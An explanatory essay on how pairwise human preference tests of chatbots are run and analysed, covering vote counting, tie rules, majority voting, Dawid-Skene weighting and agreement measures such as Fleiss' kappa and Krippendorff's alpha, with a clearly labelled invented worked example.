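# Crowdsourced pairwise preference judgements of conversational AI: majority votes, annotator agreement, significance tests and automatic metrics

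## How a pairwise comparison of two chatbots is run

In a pairwise comparison, people look at the outputs of two chatbots side by side and say which is better. Researchers use these comparisons to find out whether people prefer a new system to an older one. They usually recruit several judges online for each pair of outputs and count the votes.

*Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2020) traces pairwise comparison back at least to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In an early use on a neural chatbot, *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) compared its own network with CleverBot, a popular rule-based chatbot, on 200 questions. Four people judged each pair of answers, and a result counted if three of the four agreed. The network won 97 questions, CleverBot won 60, and 20 were ties. The judges disagreed on the other 23.

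### Why conversation has no answer key

A program can't easily mark a conversation as it would a sum, because most remarks have more than one good reply. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers with hardly a word in common. Scoring a chatbot's reply by how closely it matches a single reference answer would give most of these good answers a low score.

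Open-ended questions make up a large part of what people type into chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short English queries from real chatbot logs and had a language model sort them by whether they allow one valid response or several. This gave 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones, about three to one. They also collected 25 human judgements for each response pair in a set, and the judges often disagreed.

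Automatic metrics are scores that a program computes without a new human judgement. Some count the words a reply shares with a reference reply, and others use another language model to judge the reply. Researchers have to check these scores against people's preferences, so they collect human votes first.

### Who votes, and why they compare instead of scoring

The judges are mostly crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through a website. The group from which a study draws its judges is its annotator pool, and pools differ between studies. For years the usual website was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. According to its closure notice, it stopped accepting work on September 30, 2026, so older studies that used it can no longer be repeated on the same pool. Many recent studies recruit through Prolific, a similar service aimed at research. *Generative Interfaces for Language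 Models* (2025) hired 428 people there at $16 an hour, all native English speakers in the United States with a university degree and a record of over 1,000 earlier tasks.

Workers compare two chatbots instead of scoring each from 1 to 5 because one person's 4 is another person's 3. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) cite psychological research in which people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one on an absolute scale. In their own data, scores for a single chatbot depended heavily on the day of collection. Li and colleagues add that the first systems a worker sees push later scores up or down, so researchers can't safely compare ratings across papers.

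A comparison avoids these problems but gives less information. Scores of 5 and 2 give both the winner and the margin, while a vote gives only the winner. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) shows mathematically that comparisons are better if their noise is low enough to make up for the lost information. In its experiments on a variety of tasks, the noise per judgement was often significantly higher for scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people worked faster and agreed more when they compared, though they were judging picture captions, not chat.

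The people who have tested pairwise comparisons on dialogue don't consider it settled whether they are the better method, and neither do I, so it goes too far to prefer them in every case.

The results on dialogue are mixed. Smith and colleagues ran five methods on pairs of Facebook's BlenderBot chatbots. A method is better here if it shows a bigger gap in favour of the version the researchers expected to win. When two versions differed in the length of their replies, the wordier one won 77% of the time if workers compared whole conversations, but only 58% if the researchers derived the winner from separate 1-to-5 ratings. When the versions differed in size, the ratings did slightly better, with the larger model winning 60% of the time, against 56% when workers compared whole conversations. The researchers suggest that seeing two texts side by side may also just make length easier to notice.

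Some questions don't work well as comparisons. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked workers in a pilot which of two replies was more reasonable. The workers struggled to rank two replies that both made sense, and the team switched to a yes-or-no question.

### One study, step by step

In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) compared ten chatbots in pairs, using a procedure close to the standard one.

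The researchers began with prompts, the messages that a chatbot has to reply to. One of their prompt sets was the 200 questions from Vinyals and Le. Each system answered every prompt once, and the researchers stored the replies. A prompt and its two replies make one item.

Workers then saw the items on ChatEval, an online platform for such tests, with the replies in random order. Studies hide the systems' names because workers may vote based on a system's reputation. They shuffle the replies because some people favour whichever comes first, a tendency called position bias. Shuffling doesn't remove this bias, but it spreads the benefit over both systems.

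Workers had to decide which response "sounds better given the previous things said", or click a tie button if both were equally good. They judged items in batches of ten, which took about a minute and paid one cent per item, or roughly $6 an hour. Each answer is a vote for A, for B, or for a tie. A vote for A or B is called decisive. Three workers judged each of 200 items, giving 600 votes for a pair of systems.

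Some of these votes are based on only a few words. In one item from Sedoc and Ungar, the prompt was "Are you a robot?" One system replied "and you are?" and the other "i am a robot", and all three workers chose the second reply. Another prompt was a question about whether the chatbot runs faster if someone chases it. The replies were "i don't run" and "no, i don't." One worker voted for each reply, and the third called it a tie.

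The last step is to count the votes and calculate each system's win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins. Lee and colleagues compared DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit threads, with a model trained on everyday dialogues. On the 200 questions, DialoGPT got 55% of the votes, the other model got 29%, and 16% were ties. DialoGPT's win rate is 55% if ties are included but about 65% if they are left out (55 out of 84), so a win rate is hard to interpret without information about ties. Lee and colleagues report both kinds.

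The result also depends on whether researchers count votes or items. *MASCOT* (2026) describes a test of AI companions on 100 conversations with two voters each. The new system won 151 of the 200 votes, or 75.5%, but both voters preferred it in only 57 of the 100 conversations. Many studies reduce the votes on an item to a majority label, the answer that more than half of its voters gave. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* uses this method with three votes per item and a tie option. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports majority labels, from three non-experts who judged 150 pairs of responses with the names hidden and the order shuffled.

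### Whole conversations and forced choices

A test on single replies is cheap and puts both systems in the same situation. But Li and colleagues point out that it can't be used to detect whether a chatbot repeats itself, because repetition takes more than one turn. They instead show a worker two complete conversations and ask, for instance, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

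Workers who take part in a conversation can judge the chatbots differently from workers who only read it. Smith and colleagues compared a BlenderBot model with a version not trained on dialogue datasets. Workers who chatted live and picked between two replies at each turn preferred the dialogue-trained model in 93% of conversations, excluding the opening turn. The figure was 70% among workers who read finished conversations. The researchers guess that a nonsensical reply stands out more to the person who has just received it.

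For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 participants through Prolific, where all three work. Each participant chose their own topics and talked to two unnamed models at once. Every message went to both models, so the human side of the two conversations was identical. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie.

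Even in tests of single replies, the amount of earlier conversation in the prompt can change the result. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the 200 one-line questions, Blender, the larger BlenderBot model, received 40% of the votes and DialoGPT 36%. On prompts containing three turns of earlier conversation, Blender won by 79% to 10%.

The other main choice is whether to allow ties. In a forced-choice design, the worker has to name a winner. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes one, in which at least three people judge each pair of AI-written research reports and the majority decides. Three forced votes always produce a majority. But a worker who sees no difference still has to pick one, and that pick is recorded in the same way as a real preference.

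A tie button records that indifference, but ties can make up much of the data. Petrova and colleagues got ties in 10% of comparisons when they asked for the overall winner, and in 65% when they asked about trust, ethics and safety. A tie on that second question could mean that the models were equally trustworthy, or that an ordinary chat gave people no basis for judging trust. *HAL* (2026) uses a finer scale, from "Certainly A" through "Likely A" and "Tie" to "Certainly B", which also records how sure the voter is.

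### Single items and whole systems

Researchers can use votes to answer questions at two levels. At the item level, they ask whether individual labels are correct or whether two sets of labels match. At the system level, they ask whether the ranking or average scores of whole systems are correct. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work on 48 automated judges in which a judge's quality at one level did not always match its quality at the other.

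Whether labelling mistakes change the ranking of two chatbots depends on how close the contest is and whether the mistakes favour one chatbot. Suppose A is truly better on 120 of 200 items and B on the other 80. If a careless voter mislabels a quarter of each group, 50 labels are wrong, but A still wins by 110 to 90. Now suppose A is truly better on 104 items and B on 96. If a careful voter makes 10 mistakes, all on items that A should have won, B wins by 106 to 94, even though only 5% of the labels are wrong.

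### An invented example

The following data are invented, but the study design matches that of real ones. Systems A and B each answer 200 prompts, and three workers vote on every item, which makes 600 votes. T stands for a tie. The order of the letters doesn't matter, so AAB covers every item with two votes for A and one for B.

| Votes on the item | Items | Votes for A | Votes for B | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
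| AAA | 40 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| AAT | 30 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| AAB | 36 | 72 | 36 | 0 |
| ATT | 14 | 14 | 0 | 28 |
| ABT | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| BBB | 14 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| BBA | 24 | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| BBT | 12 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| BTT | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| TTT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 310 | 176 | 114 |

A has 51.7% of all votes, B has 29.3%, and 19.0% are ties. Among decisive votes alone, A's win rate is 63.8%. That looks like a comfortable win for A, but it leaves four questions open:

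- Which label does each item get? On 20 items the three workers gave three different answers.
- How much do the workers agree? All three gave the same answer on only 58 of the 200 items.
- Could A's lead be luck, so that other prompts or other workers would have put B in front?
- Would a program have picked the same winner without asking anyone?

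## Statistical theory: what majority voting does to the votes

In the invented example, A has more than half of the votes on 106 of the 200 items. Of these, 40 have three votes for A, 30 have two for A and one for a tie, and 36 have two for A and one for B. B has a majority on 50 items. On 24 items, at least two of the three workers voted for a tie, so the majority label is a tie. The last 20 items have one vote of each kind and no majority.

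Researchers can turn these votes into a win rate for A in at least six ways:

| What they count | Calculation | A's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All votes | 310 / 600 | 51.7% |
| All votes, with each tie as half a win | (310 + 57) / 600 | 61.2% |
| Decisive votes only | 310 / 486 | 63.8% |
| All items | 106 / 200 | 53.0% |
| All items, with each tie or no-majority item as half a win | (106 + 22) / 200 | 64.0% |
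| Decisive majority labels only | 106 / 156 | 67.9% |

All six figures come from the same 600 votes. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, counts each tie as half a win for both systems. Their win rates then add up to 100%, and ties still pull both rates towards 50%.

A is ahead of B by all these counts, but votes and labels can also produce different winners. Suppose A wins 110 items by two votes to one, and B wins 90 items by three votes to none. A then has 55% of the majority labels, but B has 380 of the 600 votes, or 63.3%, because a label doesn't record the margin. In the main example, 122 labels were decided by two votes to one, so a single worker could have changed any of them.

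### What researchers do when the votes split

When workers can choose a tie, three votes don't always produce a majority, and studies handle this differently. The simplest rule is to call a split vote a tie. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), five people judged each pair of responses, a response needed three votes to win, and a 2:2:1 split counted as a tie. In the invented example, this rule gives 44 ties. On 24 of these items most workers saw no difference between the responses, and on the other 20 the workers disagreed, but all 44 get the same label.

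That rule treats a tie vote as a third candidate that can win or block a majority. *Mitigating Unhelpfulness in Emotional Support Conversations with Multifaceted AI Feedback* (2024) treats it more like an abstention. If two people prefer A and two vote for a tie, A wins. The result is a tie only if the two responses get equal numbers of votes.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, went further in a test of simulated questions from US Supreme Court justices. If some people preferred A and the rest voted for a tie, A won, however many ties there were. But if even one person preferred B, the researchers marked the item "disagree" and later counted it as a tie, so a two-to-one vote for A was not a win for A.

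Another option is to collect more votes. *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication* (2021) had three people judge each item and added a fourth if all three gave different answers. In the invented example, one extra vote would settle each of the 20 items with three different answers. If all 20 votes went to A, A's share of decisive labels would rise from 67.9% to 71.6%, and if all went to B, it would fall to 60.2%. The winner of such an item would still have only two of the four votes, which is not a majority.

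Researchers can also add up the votes instead of using the majority label. Sedoc and Ungar subtract the votes for one system from the votes for the other, which gives each item a score from -3 to +3. For the prompt "spiderman", one worker chose "i'm not batman" and two chose "spiderman spiderman". For the prompt "what is immoral?", one worker chose "it is a sin" and two voted for a tie. Both items get a net score of 1, but the majority label is a win for the first item and a tie for the second.

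*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) uses the same method with five people and a scale from -5 to +5. Its questions leave room for personal choice, so it doesn't reduce the ratings to a single majority answer.

The rules give different results on the invented example:

| Rule | A wins | B wins | Neither | A's share of decisive labels | A's win rate with half wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
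| More than half of the votes | 106 | 50 | 44 | 67.9% | 64.0% |
| A preference outweighs ties, and opposed votes cancel | 84 | 32 | 84 | 72.4% | 63.0% |
| More votes for one system than for the other | 120 | 56 | 24 | 68.2% | 66.0% |

A's share of all 200 items ranges from 42% to 60% depending on the rule, but its win rate with half wins stays between 63% and 66%, so counting half wins makes the choice of rule less important, at least here.

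A 1952 theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May is an argument for using the last rule in the table when a study needs one label per item. May proved that for two candidates only one rule treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Under that rule the candidate with more votes wins, and indifferent voters count for neither side. The more-than-half rule fails the last condition, because if all three workers vote for a tie and one switches to A, the label is still a tie.

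A voting rule can't recover distinctions that voters had no way to record. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalScore*, replaced the tie button with "both are good" and "both are bad". A preference gave one point to the winner, "both are good" gave each response a point, and "both are bad" gave none. In one of their examples, three voters judged each of the six pairings of four responses to the same conversation, and the responses got 9, 8, 7 and 2 points for relevance. Those 18 votes produced 26 points, so at least eight of them must have been for "both are good". With an ordinary tie button, those votes would have looked the same as votes for two bad responses.

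### When three voters are better than one

The usual argument for majority voting is that people make mistakes and a group makes fewer. Suppose each item has one response that is truly better, workers cannot choose a tie, and each worker independently picks the better response with probability p.

All three workers are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability

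p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so voting cuts the error rate from 30% to 21.6%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. When p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certainly right. Adding voters has the opposite effect when p is below one half, so three workers who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

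The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but workers who share a habit tend to make the same mistakes. One such habit may be a liking for longer replies, as in the BlenderBot tests. Suppose the worse response is longer on a quarter of the items, and only 40% of workers judge these correctly. On the other items 80% are right, so the average is still 70%. A majority vote of three workers is then right on 76.0% of items instead of 78.4%, and a vote of eleven is right on 80.3% instead of 92.2%. As more voters are added, the figure eventually falls towards 75%, because a very large crowd is right on all the ordinary items and wrong on all the misleading ones.

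Extra voters correct for individual mistakes but not for shared ones. With eleven voters per item, a study's labels can be very reliable, in that another eleven people would give the same labels, even if a quarter of those labels are wrong.

### When there is no right answer

It's less clear that the calculation applies to a question like "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" People may simply like different things. Suppose that on every item 60% of the annotator pool prefers A's response and 40% prefers B's, and that the researchers pick voters at random. The formula is the same, but since nobody is making a mistake, it now gives the chance that A gets the majority label.

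| Voters per item | Majority is right, if each voter is right 70% of the time | Majority label goes to A, if 60% of people prefer A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 75.3% |

Voting makes the labels more accurate in the middle column but exaggerates A's lead in the right-hand column. For the same two chatbots and the same public, a team with three voters per item would report that A wins 64.8% of items, and a team with eleven would report 75.3%. Win rates based on majority labels are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of voters. Both teams would find about 60% if they counted individual votes.

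One study's win rate can't be converted into another's from the headline figure alone, because the amount by which majority voting exaggerates a lead depends on how opinion is divided within items. Suppose instead that everyone prefers A on 60% of the items and everyone prefers B on the rest. A again has 60% of the votes, but now it also has 60% of the majority labels, however many people vote. In the invented example, where some items are unanimous and others are split, A's share rises from 63.8% of decisive votes to 67.9% of decisive labels.

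When one worker chooses B and the other two choose A, the votes from a single round don't show whether the dissenter made a mistake, perhaps by skimming A's response, or just prefers something about B, such as its tone. Researchers have to judge that from the question they asked. A lone dissenter is probably wrong if the question was which response gets a date right, but if it was which chatbot is more pleasant, I see no reason to treat the minority vote as an error.

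### Weighting the workers

If there is a right answer, a weakness of plain majority voting is that it gives careless workers as much influence as careful ones. Lee and colleagues saw this when they compared Blender with ConvAI2, a basic model, on the 200 questions, and ConvAI2 came out 2% ahead. They then read through the votes and found 54 cases where a worker had chosen the clearly worse response. All 54 came from seven workers, out of roughly a thousand in the whole study. They concluded that ConvAI2's win didn't hold.

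The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more systematic method in 1979. It estimates the workers' reliability and the true labels together, although the researchers know neither at the start:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Build an error table for each worker. It might show that on items whose true label seems to be A, this worker votes for A 70% of the time, for B 10%, and for a tie 20%. There is one such row for each possible true label.
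3. Go back to the items and calculate how probable each true label is, given who voted for what. A vote from a reliable worker now moves the probability more than a vote from someone who seems to guess.
4. Build new error tables from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximization, or EM. It can overrule a majority. Suppose an item has no tie option, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. One worker, who is right 90% of the time, votes for A. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, vote for B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first number is four times the second, so there is an 80% probability that A is better, even though B has the majority.

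In this two-answer version, a worker with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is zero for a worker who guesses. It is negative for a worker who is usually wrong, so that worker's votes count for the other answer. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) shows that EM approximates the rule one would use if every worker's true accuracy were known, and that this rule nearly minimizes an upper bound on the average error of a weighted vote.

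Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, worked out one case where Dawid-Skene beats a plain majority vote and one where it does worse. In the first, a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. The guesses don't cancel out completely. With 10,000 voters, random guessing typically leaves one side ahead by about 100 votes, which is enough to offset the votes of 100 experts. The majority is therefore wrong on about 16% of items with 100 experts and about 46% with 10. Dawid-Skene can identify the experts if there are enough items, and its error then shrinks exponentially as the number of experts grows.

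In the second case there are two types of item, and the second type is rare. Half of the workers are right 80% of the time on the first type and guess on the second, and for the other half it is the reverse. Dawid-Skene gives each worker one error table for all items, so its estimates mostly reflect how accurate workers are on the common type. It therefore gives little weight to the only workers who do better than guessing on the rare type. A plain majority vote counts all workers equally, and with many workers it gets both types right. A chatbot test that consists mainly of small talk with a few programming questions could have the same problem.

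These results are for large crowds and long lists of items, which most chatbot studies don't have. A worker who judges one batch of ten items gives ten votes, and the model has to estimate a nine-cell table from them. Sedoc and Ungar decided against modelling individual workers because they would need many votes from each. They used a cruder filter, removing workers whose votes didn't correlate with other people's, and this discarded about 7% of the votes. Researchers also need to know who cast each vote, so they couldn't run Dawid-Skene on the table in the invented example, which only gives totals.

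The model is also circular. It has no outside source of truth, so workers look reliable if they agree with other workers who look reliable. Li and Fukumoto (2019), in *A Dataset of Crowdsourced Word Sequences*, tested a related weighting method on crowdsourced translations. It beat a version of majority voting on all three of their collections, but on the collection with more poor workers, a method that ignored reliability did slightly better. The researchers suggest that weak translators may have looked reliable because they gave similar answers.

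More fundamentally, these models assume that each item has one true label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, note that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable workers rather than to ambiguous items. This can badly misrepresent preferences. Suppose 60% of workers always choose A, the other 40% always choose B, and each judges many items. Every worker gives the same answer whether the model's first guess at the label was A or B, so the workers' error tables contain no information about any particular item. The model has only the overall frequency of the labels to go on, and A is more frequent. It therefore makes A the most probable true label on every item, and the result leaves out the preference of the 40% who chose B.

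### Keeping the disagreement

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the error tables and estimates the probability of each true label much as Dawid and Skene do, but it converts the probabilities into partial credit instead of choosing a final label. A response that is correct with probability 80% gets 0.8 points instead of 1. A system's score is its average credit.

They argue that majority labels make rankings fragile. If a label depends on one vote, a slightly different set of voters could have changed it, and enough such changes can reorder the systems. They tested this on human judgements of six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. When they repeatedly left out some voters, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority labels, 0.22 under Dawid-Skene and 0.20 under their method. With all voters included,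 majority labels and partial credit put the six models in the same order.

That is a small gain, and the test used converted votes. The votes compared pairs of responses, but the method needs a label for each response, so the researchers turned wins, ties and losses into "correct", "partial" and "incorrect". A response that beat a weak model and lost to a strong one then has conflicting labels, even if all the voters agree. Some of the disagreement in the converted data may therefore come from the choice of opponents.

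Their simulations, where the true scores are known, are also less favourable to partial credit at the usual size of a chatbot study. With three labels per item, its mean squared error was 0.0057, against 0.0048 for majority labels and 0.0036 for Dawid-Skene. With five labels, its error was 0.0024, against 0.0026 for majority labels and 0.0016 for Dawid-Skene. Partial credit did much better than majority labels when many workers were adversarial. Its rankings were slightly more stable even with three labels, but a ranking can be stable without being accurate.

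*STABLEVAL* also assumes that each response has a true level of quality. Xu and Jurgens describe methods that drop this assumption. Some predict how each annotator would vote. One of these, Jury Learning (2022), lets its user decide who sits on the jury. Others predict the whole distribution of votes on an item, so a 60:40 split can itself be the correct answer. NUTMEG (2025) is a compromise that estimates a separate true label for each demographic group.

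The main argument for these methods is that a majority label can erase a minority view, which may be what the researchers wanted to learn about. If 40% of users prefer the older chatbot, a company about to withdraw it would want to know. Even when there is a right answer, the majority label can be wrong because the experts are in the minority.

Methods that preserve every vote also preserve errors, because not all disagreement is opinion. Xu and Jurgens cite work on four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, and they acknowledge that confusion and fatigue can look like a difference in perspective. The more elaborate models also need more data about the annotators. The evidence that demographic information improves predictions is mixed, and a person's group is often a weak predictor of how that person will vote.

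For a typical chatbot comparison, I think the sensible and much simpler choice is to publish how many items received each combination of votes, instead of fitting one of these models. Majority labels can go next to these counts, with the number of voters and the rule for ties. This doesn't require deciding whether the minority was mistaken, and readers can apply a different rule if they prefer.

Three votes are too few to show how opinion divides on a single item. If 60% of people prefer A, three random voters all choose A 21.6% of the time and all choose B 6.4% of the time. On some items, therefore, all three voters choose B even though most people prefer A.

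## Statistical theory: what an agreement figure means

Studies that publish majority labels often also report a measure of how well the workers agreed, such as "Fleiss' kappa = 0.17", where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa depends on more than how careful the workers were, and a conclusion about which chatbot people prefer can be sound even when kappa is low.

### Raw agreement and luck

The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of pairs of votes on the same item that match. Three votes make three pairs. All three pairs match on an item with the votes AAA, one matches on AAB or AAT, and none match on ABT. In the invented example, 58 items are unanimous and 122 split two to one, which gives 58 × 3 + 122 = 296 matching pairs out of 600, or a raw agreement of 0.493.

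Annotators sometimes match by chance, and the amount of chance agreement differs between studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons for this difference. Two people who pick at random agree half of the time if there are two answers, but a third of the time if there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one answer is very common. If 95% of labels are the same, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²).

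Looser counts make agreement look even stronger. In the invented example, at least two of the three workers agreed on 180 of the 200 items, or 90%. But if three votes were drawn at random from all the votes, at least two would match about 83% of the time. The only other outcome is one vote of each kind, which has a probability of 6 × 0.517 × 0.293 × 0.190, or 17%. Without a tie button, the figure would be 100% in every study, because at least two of any three votes would have to match.

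DeVault and colleagues proposed a measure called weak agreement in 2011, and Lee and colleagues used it alongside kappa. A response passes if at least one worker prefers it. In the invented example, A's responses pass on 164 items and B's on 112. Despite its name, the measure tends to fall as workers agree more. If the 600 votes were scattered at random over the items, A would pass on about 89% of them, not 82%. The measure can show how many responses somebody likes, but it's a poor guide to whether people agree. Lee and colleagues also counted the items on which both systems got at least one vote. The invented example has 80 of these, and they are more serious conflicts than a split between A and a tie.

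### Kappa and alpha

Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement with the agreement that one would expect from luck:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 0 if people agree as often as chance predicts, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than chance predicts. The versions of kappa differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance.

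Cohen's kappa (1960) measures agreement between two people who judge the same items, correcting for the agreement expected by chance from how often each person uses each label. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One labels 30 remarks as statements and the other labels 40. By chance, both would say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of remarks and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.35.

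Crowdsourced studies rarely have the same two people on every item. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, pools everyone's votes, so different workers can judge different items as long as each item gets the same number of votes. In the invented example, the vote shares of A, B and ties give an expected agreement of

0.517² + 0.293² + 0.190² = 0.389,

and kappa is (0.493 − 0.389) / (1 − 0.389) = 0.17. The workers achieved about a sixth of the agreement that was possible beyond luck.

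Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed figure is the average disagreement between votes on the same item, and the expected figure is the average disagreement between any two votes in the dataset. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four people and 12 items in which 7 of the 48 judgements are missing. An item with only one judgement is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with, and each remaining item is weighted by its number of judgements. Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. In Krippendorff's example, alpha is 0.743 if the five possible answers are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks. It is higher for ranks because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring ranks.

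| Coefficient | Who votes | Can votes be missing? | Can it use the order of the answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two people on every item | No | Only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number of people, who can differ between items | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of people, who can differ between items | Yes | Yes |

Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical for a large study with no missing votes. In the invented example, both are 0.17 if A, B and tie are treated as three unrelated answers. If a tie is treated as lying between a win for A and a win for B, a vote for A conflicts more with a vote for B than with a tie, and ordinal alpha is 0.20. If a tie is treated as an abstention, and so as a missing vote, alpha is 0.26. All three treatments are defensible, so an agreement coefficient, like a win rate, is hard to interpret unless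 the paper states how it treats ties.

### Where the labels come from

Many papers translate kappa into words, using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

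Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for describing kappa values in one example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary", and they gave no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular purpose.

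The labels also mean different things in different studies. Suppose two workers are each right 85% of the time, all the answers are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Kappa is then 0.49 ("moderate") with two possible answers, 0.60 with three and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten, even though the workers are equally accurate in each case.

A label can also hide how imprecise the estimate is. *MedBench v5* (2026), a test of medical AI systems, compared automatic scores with human ratings on 440 answers and reported a weighted kappa of 0.32, which it called "fair" agreement. The 95% interval ran from 0.20 to 0.43, or from the top of "slight" to the bottom of "moderate".

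Krippendorff's limits are stricter. Researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw tentative conclusions from 0.667 upwards, but should discard anything lower. By this standard, they would discard the data from both the invented example and the two neurologists. His more recent advice, as summarised in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-analysis software, is to demand more than the usual cut-offs if a mistake could endanger someone's life.

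These limits came from content analysis, in which trained readers code texts, such as newspaper articles, so that researchers can look for relationships between the codes. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 limit to Krippendorff's 1980 observation that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" below that level of reliability. A researcher who only wants to know which of two chatbots wins more votes isn't correlating such variables, so it's unclear why the same limit should apply.

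Reidsma and Carletta also showed that a kappa of 0.8 doesn't guarantee much. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, added simulated coder errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels. When the errors were random, the network did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappas, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. This made its measured accuracy higher than its real accuracy, in some cases even with a kappa above 0.8.

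Chatbot studies face a similar danger when annotators share a preference for longer replies. This preference raises raw agreement, and usually kappa too, as long as neither system is always the wordier one.

### Near-perfect agreement with a kappa of zero

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences when they should and set them aside when they shouldn't. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs of situations, judging among other things whether each pair was a properly controlled comparison. On that question, the first annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the second accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.

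If one annotator accepts every pair and another accepts 99.5% of them, they agree on exactly 99.5% of the pairs, whichever ones the second rejects. The agreement expected by chance is also 99.5%, so kappa is zero. On another question, the annotators accepted 397 and 394 of 400 situations as natural and answerable, and never rejected the same one. They agreed on 97.75%, against 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. On a third question, both annotators accepted everything, so kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

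The same two people got a kappa of 0.985 when they judged whether the preference applied in each situation. Their raw agreement was 99.25%, slightly lower than on the question with a kappa of 0. Kappa was higher here because about half of the answers were yes, so chance alone would produce only about 50% agreement.

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. Lu and colleagues point out that agreement on the common answer doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions. With one rejection in 200 pairs, the data give almost no evidence of whether these annotators would recognise a bad pair. A kappa of 0 is a reasonable answer to that question but a misleading summary of how often they agreed.

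Ratings can also show high agreement but low alpha. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people rated conversations with voice assistants. For one quality, nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale. The raters agreed on the vast majority of sessions, but alpha was close to zero.

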